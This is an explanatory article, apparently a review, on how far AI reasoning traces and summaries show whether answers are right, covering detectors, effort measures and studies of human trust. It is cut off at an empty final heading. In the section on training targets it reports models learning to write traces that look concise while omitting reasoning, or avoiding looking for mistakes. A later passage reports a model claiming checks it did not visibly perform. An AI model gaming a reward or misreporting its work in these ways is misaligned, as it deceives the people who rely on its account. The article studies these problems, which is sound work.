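The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. RACE, a detector that measures agreement among both reasoning paths and answers, scored 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE on puzzles that Gemma 3 27B had tried to solve. On science questions with the same model, it scored 0.24 under FORCE, which is much worse than guessing, and 0.59 under REMOVE. The reasoning was identical under FORCE and REMOVE, so the differences in score came from how the answer appeared.

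Using the answer is a reasonable way to predict whether it is correct. If a model reaches 41 in nine of ten attempts, the agreement is some evidence for 41. The resulting score is misleading only when someone presents it as an assessment of the reasoning.

Zollicoffer and colleagues built their own detector, TRACT, from simple features of the wording, such as the number of self-directed questions, whether hedging increases over the trace, how much step length varies, and whether separate attempts use similar words. Its scores barely changed between the two tests in most settings, but under FORCE they ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 across models and tasks. Combining it with the best of the other detectors raised its average score for every model, for example from 0.59 to 0.79 for Amazon's Nova Pro. The researchers stress that TRACT looks for signs of unsettled reasoning and doesn't verify any steps.

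A prose summary probably wouldn't preserve most of these features. A summariser writes its own sentences, so the hedges, questions and step lengths in the summary would partly reflect the summariser's style. Summaries can also leave out abandoned attempts, which would change the failed-step fraction. Evidence that a statistic predicts correctness when measured on traces therefore doesn't show that it does so when measured on summaries.

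### From a statistic to a probability

Even a reliable predictor doesn't determine how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose a tidy outline, with no abandoned attempts, appears in 70 per cent of right traces and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time on questions like this one, then

P(right | tidy) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 87.5%

The same outline means something different when the model's accuracy, or base rate, is different.

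| Model's accuracy on such questions | Chance of a right answer if the outline is tidy | Chance if it is untidy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 63.6% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 30.4% | 11.1% |

In each row, a tidy outline multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. But an answer with an untidy outline from the model that is right 80 per cent of the time is more likely to be correct than one with a tidy outline from the model that is right half the time. A reader who didn't know the base rates would trust the wrong one. The base rate for a particular question is also hard to know, because it depends on how difficult the question is for the model, which the reader may not know.

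This is why predicting correctness differs from measuring it. A measurement would have to change if the answer's correctness changed. Suppose the question had left out the words "but not both" and asked only how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, so that the right answer was 47. Trace B could contain the same calculation and check, and its outline and failed-step fraction would be identical, but its answer would now be right.

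### Applying a statistic to a new model

The calculation also assumes that the 70 and 40 per cent figures hold for the model in question, and there are good reasons to doubt that. More review was associated with better answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, but with worse answers for most other models. When Feng and colleagues compared average values across models, they found no consistent pattern, although models with lower failed-step fractions tended to be more accurate on the science questions.

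On one set of older competition problems, choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced the accuracy of Qwen models to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect this happened because the models had been trained on many of these problems. On newer problems, the Qwen models behaved like the other models.

Researchers often have to adjust their methods to each model, and sometimes to the difficulty of the problem. Sourav and Balwani set each model's warning thresholds using its own correct traces. Li, Wang and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models and say they would have to retune and recheck the part of their system that interprets each step for another model family. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) use step labels to stop a model once it seems to have moved from working out an answer to checking it. They needed a more cautious threshold for harder problems.

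Users of closed models can't repeat this work on the raw traces. They could instead calibrate the summaries by asking the model many questions with known answers, recording some feature of each summary, and counting how often the feature appears with right and wrong answers. The figures would apply to that combination of model, summariser and type of question, and changing any of these could make them out of date.

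### When the statistic becomes a target

Developers may also train models to score well on a statistic, which can then stop being a good measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to training by reward, describes this problem as a form of Goodhart's law. It cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on models trained to score well with an imperfect automatic judge. With enough training, the judge's scores can keep rising while performance by a more reliable standard falls.

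Rewards for brevity, for example, can lead models to write traces that look concise but leave out part of the reasoning, according to *InfoDensity* (2026). Similarly, a reward for a low failed-step fraction might teach a model to avoid mistakes, as the developer wants, or it might teach the model not to look for them. In trace A, stopping at step 6 would have removed the abandoned attempt and left the answer at 47. Penalising words such as "alternatively" would carry the same risk. Li, Wang and colleagues found that half of the steps such words flag as premature switches abandoned lines of reasoning that had already failed.

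*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find the best explanation for a set of facts, rates candidate measures by how easily a model could raise them through style or length alone. It chooses two measures of how the trace uses evidence, partly because they are harder to inflate.

Rewarding structure can still improve answers. *SARL* (2026) rewards models for how their reasoning steps connect, without using correct answers. Training raised the structure score on all four mathematics tests, including by 179 per cent on AIME 2025. Responses became shorter on average, and accuracy improved. Kim and Yang found that adding their structural score to a reward for right answers and length also improved results on science questions outside the training set.

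These gains don't show that the statistic remains useful to a reader. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent, and tidy outlines then appear in 95 per cent of right traces and 90 per cent of wrong ones. A tidy outline would raise the chance that the answer is right only from 60 to about 61 per cent. It would multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.06, down from 1.75 before training.

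### When right traces and right answers come apart

The statistics above are indirect signs of good reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the premise more directly in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* by checking the content of the traces. They used questions such as which employer a person worked for while also working somewhere else, each with an accompanying set of facts or passage. A short trace for such a question identifies its type and the relevant fact, and a program can check both steps.

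The researchers trained small models on three sets of questions. One group of models learned from correct traces, a second from traces with the wrong question type and irrelevant facts, and a third from the answers alone. The final answers in the training data were always right. The table shows how often each model answered new questions correctly.

| Test and model | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | No traces |
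|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events), Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| MARCO QA (web searches), Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| MARCO QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.7% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| bAbI QA (short stories), Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| bAbI QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.5% |

Training on incorrect traces gave better answers than training on correct ones in three of the six comparisons. On the first test, a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 82.0 per cent with correct traces, 79.3 per cent with incorrect ones and 82.9 per cent with no traces.

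In the models' own responses, the trace was often wrong when the answer was right, or the reverse. On bAbI, 71.5 per cent of responses had a right answer after a wrong trace and only 22.6 per cent had both right, so about three-quarters of the right answers followed a wrong trace. For the small Llama model on CoTemp, correct traces came before wrong answers in up to 51.8 per cent of cases. The paper's headline figure is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 per cent of test problems. That figure depends partly on how many traces were correct, so it isn't the chance that a correct trace ends in a right answer.

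Bhambri and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship between a correct trace and a correct answer in the two small models trained on incorrect traces. They conclude that the two are independent, but failing to detect a relationship doesn't prove that there is none. Training had also taught these models to separate the two, because the examples paired incorrect traces with correct answers.

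The experiment shows that training can break the link between a correct trace and a correct answer. It is weaker evidence about models that have to work through a long problem, because the traces here have only two steps, and a model can name the wrong type of question but still pick the right fact. The researchers limit their conclusions to this kind of question and to the models they tested. In a complete mathematical argument, true premises and valid steps guarantee the conclusion, so a correct trace still predicts a correct answer when someone has checked the reasoning, but this doesn't justify treating a plausible trace as correct.

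### Ratings of traces and summaries

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate four types of trace, 25 per type. One group read raw traces from DeepSeek R1, and another read summaries of such traces, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o mini to keep under 100 words each. A third group read the short, correct traces that the program wrote, and the fourth read explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote afterwards. The table shows ratings from 1 to 5 for the first three groups.

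| Statement or question | Raw traces | Summaries | Correct short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| It is consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.31 |

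Readers found the summaries much easier to follow, although the significance tests in an earlier paper by Bhambri and colleagues, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), compare the raw traces only with the correct short traces.

The ratings for gaps are the most revealing, because readers rated the summaries as having fewer gaps even though a summary of fewer than 100 words leaves out much of a long trace. Readers who saw only a summary could not know what it left out, so they were probably judging how smoothly it read. In one example, a politician joined the European Parliament in 2019 and a new party in 2022. The raw trace gives no date for his leaving the parliament, but the summary states that he joined the party after his time there.

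## Measuring effort

A summary that reports several checks can make it seem that the model worked hard. People use "effort" to mean at least four different things, and the table applies each to the two solutions of the counting problem.

| Meaning of effort | Trace A (answers 41) | Trace B (answers 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | Ten steps of text | Seven steps of text |
| Effort setting the user chose | Could be the same for both | Could be the same for both |
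| Work that changed the answer | Step 7 takes the model from 47 to 41 | Nothing after step 5 |
| Appearance of diligence | A correction and a check | A correction and a check |

The same one-line summary fits both traces, so its length can't show how they differ in tokens or useful work. The summary conveys only the appearance of diligence, and its length doesn't measure that either, since "Verified three ways" sounds more diligent than a longer sentence that lists the sums.

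### Token counts and summary length

Anthropic charges for all the thinking tokens a model generates, not for the tokens in the summary, and warns that the billed token count won't match the visible text. The charge is the same when a developer receives an empty field instead of a summary.

OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens separately, and a developer can read this count without requesting a summary. In a sample response from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens.

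The length of a summary depends partly on the summariser. OpenAI has concise and detailed summarisers, and different models support different ones. Anthropic's summaries for its older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are more detailed at the beginning than later on. One summary could therefore be twice as long as another even if the traces were equally long.

The effort setting lets a user request more or less work from a model. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "xhigh", though not every model supports all of them. The same setting can produce very different token counts because the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Anthropic describes its setting as "soft guidance". It applies to the whole response, including the answer, and a model may skip thinking on a simple request.

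OpenAI's sample summary for the question about the capital of France contains about 75 words of deliberation over a six-word answer, although the request set effort to low. Anthropic's sample summary for the greatest common divisor problem is much shorter but describes more work, since it includes every division.

A model can also claim work that doesn't appear in its text. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) asked models to count identical items in a list. One model gave a count of 36 for a list of 37 items and wrote, "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but the visible text contained no counting. Some providers in the study return only a paraphrase of the hidden trace, so the model may have counted the items in text that a summariser left out, or it may never have written out a count.

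### When the answer stops changing

The true token count is a better measure of computation than the length of a summary, but some of those tokens may not have affected the answer. The step advantage, described earlier, measures how much each step changes the chance of the final answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the point at which the answer stops changing.

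They let a model finish its trace, then cut the trace off after each sentence. At each cut, they added the marker that ends the thinking and the opening of an answer, which forced the model to answer at once. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aᵢ is the answer after i sentences. The last change comes just after sentence

t* = max {i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁}

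If each step counts as one sentence, the forced answer in trace A might be 47 after steps 5 and 6 and 41 from step 7 onwards. Then t* = 6, and the model would have written steps 8 to 10 after its answer had settled. In trace B, the answer might settle at step 5, and the model would have written steps 6 and 7 after that.

Forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, so the researchers also calculated results that ignore these brief changes. By this measure, Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer on only 32 per cent of questions, averaged over four kinds of task. Where it did change its answer, it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The table shows these results for each kind of task.

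| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 | 57% |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 45% |
| Questions with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 | 52% |

On three harder tests, the share of the trace that came after the model last changed its answer ranged from 33 per cent on competition mathematics to 67 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only 5.2 per cent of the answers on Humanity's Last Exam were right, so the model had usually settled on a wrong answer.

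Text after the last change isn't necessarily wasted. The listing in step 9 of trace A left the answer at 41, but it could have exposed a mistake if there had been one. Nobody can tell which change is the last until the trace is complete. Removing nearly all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 60 percentage points on numerical questions and 15 on multiple choice.

Datta and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to stop the model about 500 tokens early while losing less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. A reader of a summary has no access to these activations.

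Other experiments suggest that much of a trace is dispensable. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied 866 Python programming tasks. In one case, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. The researchers gave the same model, with reasoning turned off, only the first half of each stored trace and asked it to write a solution. Accuracy was not significantly lower than with the full trace. On one set of tasks, it was 74.2 per cent with the first half of the model's own traces and 76.8 per cent with the full traces, so the second half may have helped a little.

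*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes token consumption from token waste in agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. It defines waste as content that can be removed without losing useful work, such as a restatement of the instructions or a second look at an unchanged file. A language model marked the waste in the reasoning of Kimi-K3, which exposes its full trace. The researchers deleted the marked text from earlier turns and had Kimi-K3 choose its next action 16 times with the deletions and 16 times without.

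On software engineering tasks, deleting the marked waste significantly changed the choice of next action in 3.0 per cent of turns, compared with 25.0 per cent for deleting all the earlier reasoning. Removing waste as the agent worked cut 41 to 46 per cent of the reasoning and largely preserved the agent's performance. However, the judge wasn't always right. On a second set of tasks, deleting the waste it had marked in the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3 to 65.6 per cent.

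### Length and difficulty

People often take a long trace as a sign that the problem was hard. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* using mazes, because they could measure a maze's difficulty exactly. They counted the operations that A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route, needed to solve it. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the steps A* took to solve it.

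Longer traces tended to go with harder mazes among new mazes from the same generator. The relationship disappeared on mazes from a generator with a very different style. The model also found a valid route through only five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires. The model had only about 380 million parameters and learned to imitate a single algorithm, so this is weak evidence about commercial models.

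Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models used more reasoning tokens on questions that took people longer, even after controlling for question length. The result was highly significant for gpt-oss-120b. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found the same tendency in OpenAI's o4-mini but no general correspondence across models. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that the tokens in a trace may reflect stylistic habits or conventions for following instructions.

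Many large models do produce longer traces for harder questions. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) divided competition mathematics questions into thirds by how often each model got them right. Models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest. But a question may be difficult for a model because it is unfamiliar, so the result is compatible with Palod and colleagues' explanation.

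### Long traces that fail

In the counting study, Dai and Fan define a model's capacity as the length of the longest list it usually counts exactly. The median capacity was 50 items. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the models used on lists longer than their capacity.

| Result | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Right number | About 2,100 |
| Wrong number | About 2,700 |
| No number | About 6,400 |

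Nearly all the traces that gave no number had reached the token limit. Dai and Fan present these figures only as a description. A hard list can both take more tokens and cause a failure, so the figures don't show that extra tokens caused the mistakes.

The visible text also often failed to show how the models reached their answers. In 434 of 697 traces with a wrong or missing number, the result didn't follow from the working shown. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's capacity, 30 came without a completed count. One model stopped counting at 93 but gave the correct answer, 198.

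The same pattern appears in programming. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used three models to judge whether traces were coherent, and people settled the uncertain cases. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, traces judged invalid contained 6,609 tokens, compared with 3,690 for valid ones. When the task was to write new code, the figures were 17,163 and 7,102. The judges may have marked some traces invalid because they wandered, in which case part of the difference would come from how validity was defined.

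### Why an average gain can't grade one trace

Extra computation can still improve results. Huang and colleagues found that turning reasoning on in Qwen3-32B raised its accuracy on one set of programming tasks from 71.1 to 76.5 per cent. It also raised the share of real software bugs the model fixed from 3.5 to 7.9 per cent. On a third set of tasks, the model used a median of more than 2,000 reasoning tokens per task without a significant gain.

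The benefit of reasoning depends on whether the task suits written working. Dai and Fan ran 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. When they asked 13 models to track objects through a series of swaps, reasoning increased the number of swaps the models could handle by a median factor of 4.6. Their explanation is that a model can write down where each object is after each swap, whereas a running count doesn't show which of many identical items the model has reached.

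*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of how well models operate a computer, shows that the relationship between reasoning and performance can differ within and across models. Raising the effort setting from low to high significantly improved the performance of five of ten models, made no significant difference to four and harmed one. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent because repetitive reasoning used up its limit of 20 steps. Across the ten models, however, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to do worse (correlation −0.70).

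Researchers can change the effort setting to compare the same model on the same tasks with more and less computation. The length of a single trace also depends on how hard the question was and how well the attempt went. The invented figures below show how more computation can help even though longer traces are more often wrong.

| Effort setting | Right answers | Average tokens when right | Average tokens when wrong | Average tokens overall |
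|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 2,500 | 3,750 | 3,000 |
| High | 75% | 5,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |

The high setting doubles the number of tokens and produces more right answers, but wrong traces are longer than right ones at both settings. A reader who trusted longer traces would therefore be misled when comparing traces from the same setting. Trusting shorter traces would also fail when comparing across settings, because the average wrong trace at the low setting is shorter than the average right trace at the high setting.

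Real traces behave similarly. Hassid and colleagues generated 20 answers to each mathematics question. For the largest DeepSeek model they tested, the shortest trace gave the right answer 83.3 per cent of the time, a random one 78.2 per cent and the longest 58.9 per cent. Trace length is useful for choosing among several attempts at one question, but much less useful for judging a single attempt.

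A smaller DeepSeek model used an average of 13,700 tokens on wrong answers to the easiest third of the questions and 14,400 on right answers to the hardest third, so a 14,000-token trace could easily be either. Shorter traces also lost their advantage on the hardest third of a set of science questions, where right answers took as many tokens as wrong ones or slightly more for all four models.

The relationship between length and accuracy can reverse when the effort setting changes. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorted traces into five groups by length and compared the groups' average accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.50 at low effort, −0.37 at medium and −0.96 at high. These correlations use group averages, so they exaggerate how well length predicts whether an individual trace reaches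 the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) may help explain the reversal. It found that on several competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell.

Chen, Peng and colleagues propose measuring effort inside the model instead. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from every layer. They count a token as "deep-thinking" if this prediction comes close to the final one only in about the last 15 per cent of layers. Predictions of common function words often settle early, while predictions of the result after an equals sign tend to settle late. Across eight model configurations and four tests, the share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the number of tokens. But for one model on one of the tests, the share's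 correlation with accuracy was −0.66. Calculating the share also requires access to the model's layers, which commercial providers don't offer alongside their summaries.

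## Whether summaries help people trust the right answers

A summary that is weak evidence about the reasoning would still be useful if it helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A careful summary of trace B, which reaches the wrong answer of 47 on the counting problem, might help a reader notice that no step deals with the words "but not both", but the phrase "corrects for overlap, checks" might reassure them instead. Three studies from 2026 tested how people respond to summaries and other displays of reasoning.

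### What trust means

The word "trust" can refer to several things that don't always match. Felt trust is what people report, for example by rating the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs". Reliance is what they do, such as copying an answer or betting money that it is right. The trust an answer deserves is the probability that it is right, which depends on the model and the question but not on the reader. Trust is calibrated when people rely on right answers and not on wrong ones.

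Ratings of trust don't show how much people rely on a model. A reader who trusts the model a great deal might still recount the multiples and reject 47, while another who trusts it very little might copy 47 because time is short. Neither ratings nor reliance shows whether the trust is calibrated.

Researchers need separate measures for these. The first is false trust:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

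The second is discrimination, which is how well a person's judgements separate right answers from wrong ones. A simple measure is the share of right answers the person accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. The third is calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. In the invented example below, a person judges ten right and ten wrong answers in each of three settings.

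| | Answer only | With a reassuring summary | With a useful summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False trust | 5/11 = 45% | 7/15 = 47% | 4/12 = 33% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 10 points | 40 points |
| Judgements that are correct | 11/20 = 55% | 11/20 = 55% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Average confidence in the judgements | 65% | 80% | 70% |
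| Overconfidence | 10 points | 25 points | None |

The reassuring summary makes the person accept more answers and feel surer, but it doesn't improve their judgements. The useful summary improves all three measures.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A person who is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which judgements are right. False trust can also be misleading on its own. If someone accepts every answer, their false trust is 50 per cent when half the answers are wrong and 10 per cent when one in ten is. Someone who accepts only a single right answer has a false trust of zero, despite rejecting all the other right answers. The clearest results therefore give the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

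### More trust, but no better judgement

The largest of the three studies, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), compared showing a summary with showing none, using the same model. Its 559 participants each worked on ten logical reasoning problems like those in the American law-school admission test and had to send a chatbot at least one message about every problem. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and a second saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning. A third saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

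The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot was right five times out of ten, so a person who copied every answer would score 5. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right.

| Average per person | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
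| Own estimate of problems right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 6.5 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Overconfidence | 18.9 points | 22.2 points | 26.5 points |

The summary significantly increased how much trust people felt, but only by about a fifth of a point. It did not significantly change how many problems they solved. The 95 per cent interval for that effect, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, is about −0.4 to +0.2 problems, so a large benefit is unlikely.

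People's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well in any of the three groups, and the groups differed little. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 59 per cent of the time with either the answer only or a summary, and about 56 per cent with a full trace. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

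Fernandes and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which combines discrimination and calibration. If cᵢ is a person's confidence on problem i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over n problems

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The averages were 0.289 with the answer only, 0.296 with a summary and 0.342 with a full trace. A person who reported 50 per cent confidence every time would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

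Contrary to the researchers' predictions, summaries didn't give people the most accurate view of their own performance, and seeing reasoning didn't raise their scores. The researchers suggest that people mistake the ease and appeal of the interaction for evidence that they are doing well. Participants who saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use, and those who gave it higher ratings for this tended to overestimate their scores more. The researchers measured both the ratings and the overestimation after the task, so the link doesn't establish that enjoyment caused the overestimation.

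People's reports of how carefully they thought were also a poor guide to how accurately they judged their scores. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using the chatbot overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (correlation 0.18).

The result for full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 returns only summaries, so the full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models got half of the problems right, but they may have differed in the kinds of mistakes they made or in how clearly they wrote. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. That group's lower scores could come from the length of the trace, the model's style or the way the answer appeared. Comparing the summary with the answer alone avoids this problem, because both groups used GPT-5.

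The study measured how much trust people felt and how good their own answers were. Participants weren't asked to accept or reject the chatbot's answer, so the results can't show directly whether summaries made them accept more wrong answers.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to accept or reject DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics of these subjects, but most couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

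The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, one also saw the full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace that GPT-4o mini had written in fewer than 250 words. The other two saw explanations that DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards, without access to the trace. The one-sided explanation argued that the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The two-sided explanation gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

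| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

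In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Full traces made people more likely to accept right answers and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, so people told right answers from wrong ones as well as they did with two-sided explanations. These results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also describe the two-sided group as the only one to accept both more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the group with summaries did so too.

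The paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in its results, false trust was highest with no explanation. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that people with limited knowledge can't tell whether an answer is right when they see only the answer. The one-sided explanation fits the researchers' description best, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

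These comparisons are all uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgements were independent, the difference in each acceptance rate between the summary and answer-only groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points, while the observed differences were 5.6 points for right answers and 3.2 for wrong ones. The apparent gain in discrimination of 8.8 points, from 6.2 to 15.0, would have a margin of about 19 points.

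The statistical tests in the appendix compare each group only with the two-sided group. People shown only the answer judged significantly fewer answers correctly than people shown two-sided explanations (p = 0.032), and people shown one-sided explanations accepted significantly more wrong answers (p = 0.017). The summary group did not differ significantly from the two-sided group in overall accuracy or in how often it accepted right or wrong answers. No test compares summaries or full traces with the answer alone. The study therefore doesn't establish that summaries help or harm people's judgement.

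The false-trust figures also reflect the decision to make half the answers wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, false trust would be about 8 per cent with summaries and 9 per cent with the answer alone.

### When a summary seems helpful

Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written without seeing the reasoning, compared with 72.4 per cent of the two-sided explanations, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the full traces.

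People accepted the answer 77.3 per cent of the time when they found the summary helpful and 25.0 per cent of the time when they didn't. But they judged the answer correctly about equally often in both cases (57.0 and 58.3 per cent). The paper's figures imply that 48 per cent of the answers with summaries people found helpful were wrong, compared with 53 per cent of the others. So whether people found a summary helpful was closely related to whether they relied on the answer, but hardly related to whether the answer was right. This is a reason for caution about the high ratings that readers gave to summaries in the study by Bhambri and colleagues.

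One problem in the study, evaluating an integral, suggests why a summary can be easy to follow but hard to check. The full trace shows the integration by parts line by line. The summary explains how to simplify the problem, then gives the result "after performing the necessary calculations", without the steps a reader would need to check for a sign error.

### What a two-sided explanation adds

For the same integral, the two-sided explanation includes the warning that a sign error in one part of the calculation would give another of the multiple-choice options. The answer was right, so the arguments against it described mistakes that the model might have made but hadn't, though they still gave the reader something specific to check.

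For the answer 47 in the counting problem, the case in favour might be that 33 + 20 − 6 corrects for double counting. The case against might be that the question excludes multiples of 15 altogether, so another 6 must be subtracted. A reader could decide between them by rereading the question. For the correct answer, 41, an honest case against would have to be weaker, such as that someone may have miscounted the multiples.

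Two-sided explanations help only if the case against an answer is usually stronger when the answer is wrong. If a model can argue equally well against any answer, people will become more doubtful of every answer and accept fewer right ones. In the study, people with two-sided explanations accepted more right answers than people with none, so general doubt doesn't explain the result. Two-sided explanations could also be up to 500 words long, twice the limit for summaries and one-sided explanations, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra detail.

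A two-sided explanation helps the reader assess the answer, but it doesn't summarize the trace. The model that writes it is given only the question and the answer, so the explanation can't show how the original model reasoned.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a related design called Evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in 2023. The design gives evidence for and against every possible outcome and recommends none. For the counting problem, a reader would see the cases for 41 and 47 side by side and quickly find that they differ over the meaning of "but not both".

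### How much the reader already knows

Before seeing each answer, participants in the study by Palod and colleagues said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table gives the share of their judgements that were correct, with false trust in brackets.

| Reader's knowledge | Answer only | Summary | Full trace | Two-sided explanation |
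|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% (29.2%) | 79.2% (21.4%) | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.5% (28.6%) |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% (51.0%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 64.0% (35.7%) |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% (54.3%) | 57.0% (48.1%) | 58.9% (43.9%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who said they knew the answer did equally well with or without a summary. Summaries were least useful to people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. Their judgements were correct 51.8 per cent of the time with a summary, slightly less often with no explanation, and 64.0 per cent of the time with a two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that such people are especially likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a short summary of the reasoning.

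People who couldn't solve the problem did better with a summary than with the answer alone, and about as well as with a two-sided explanation. One would expect the opposite if summaries mainly misled people who couldn't check them.

The pattern may not be reliable, because each cell contains only some of a group's 200 or so judgements and the paper reports no significance tests for these results. People who knew the answer and saw a two-sided explanation may have scored low because the arguments against right answers caused needless doubt, or by chance.

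### Finding the faulty step

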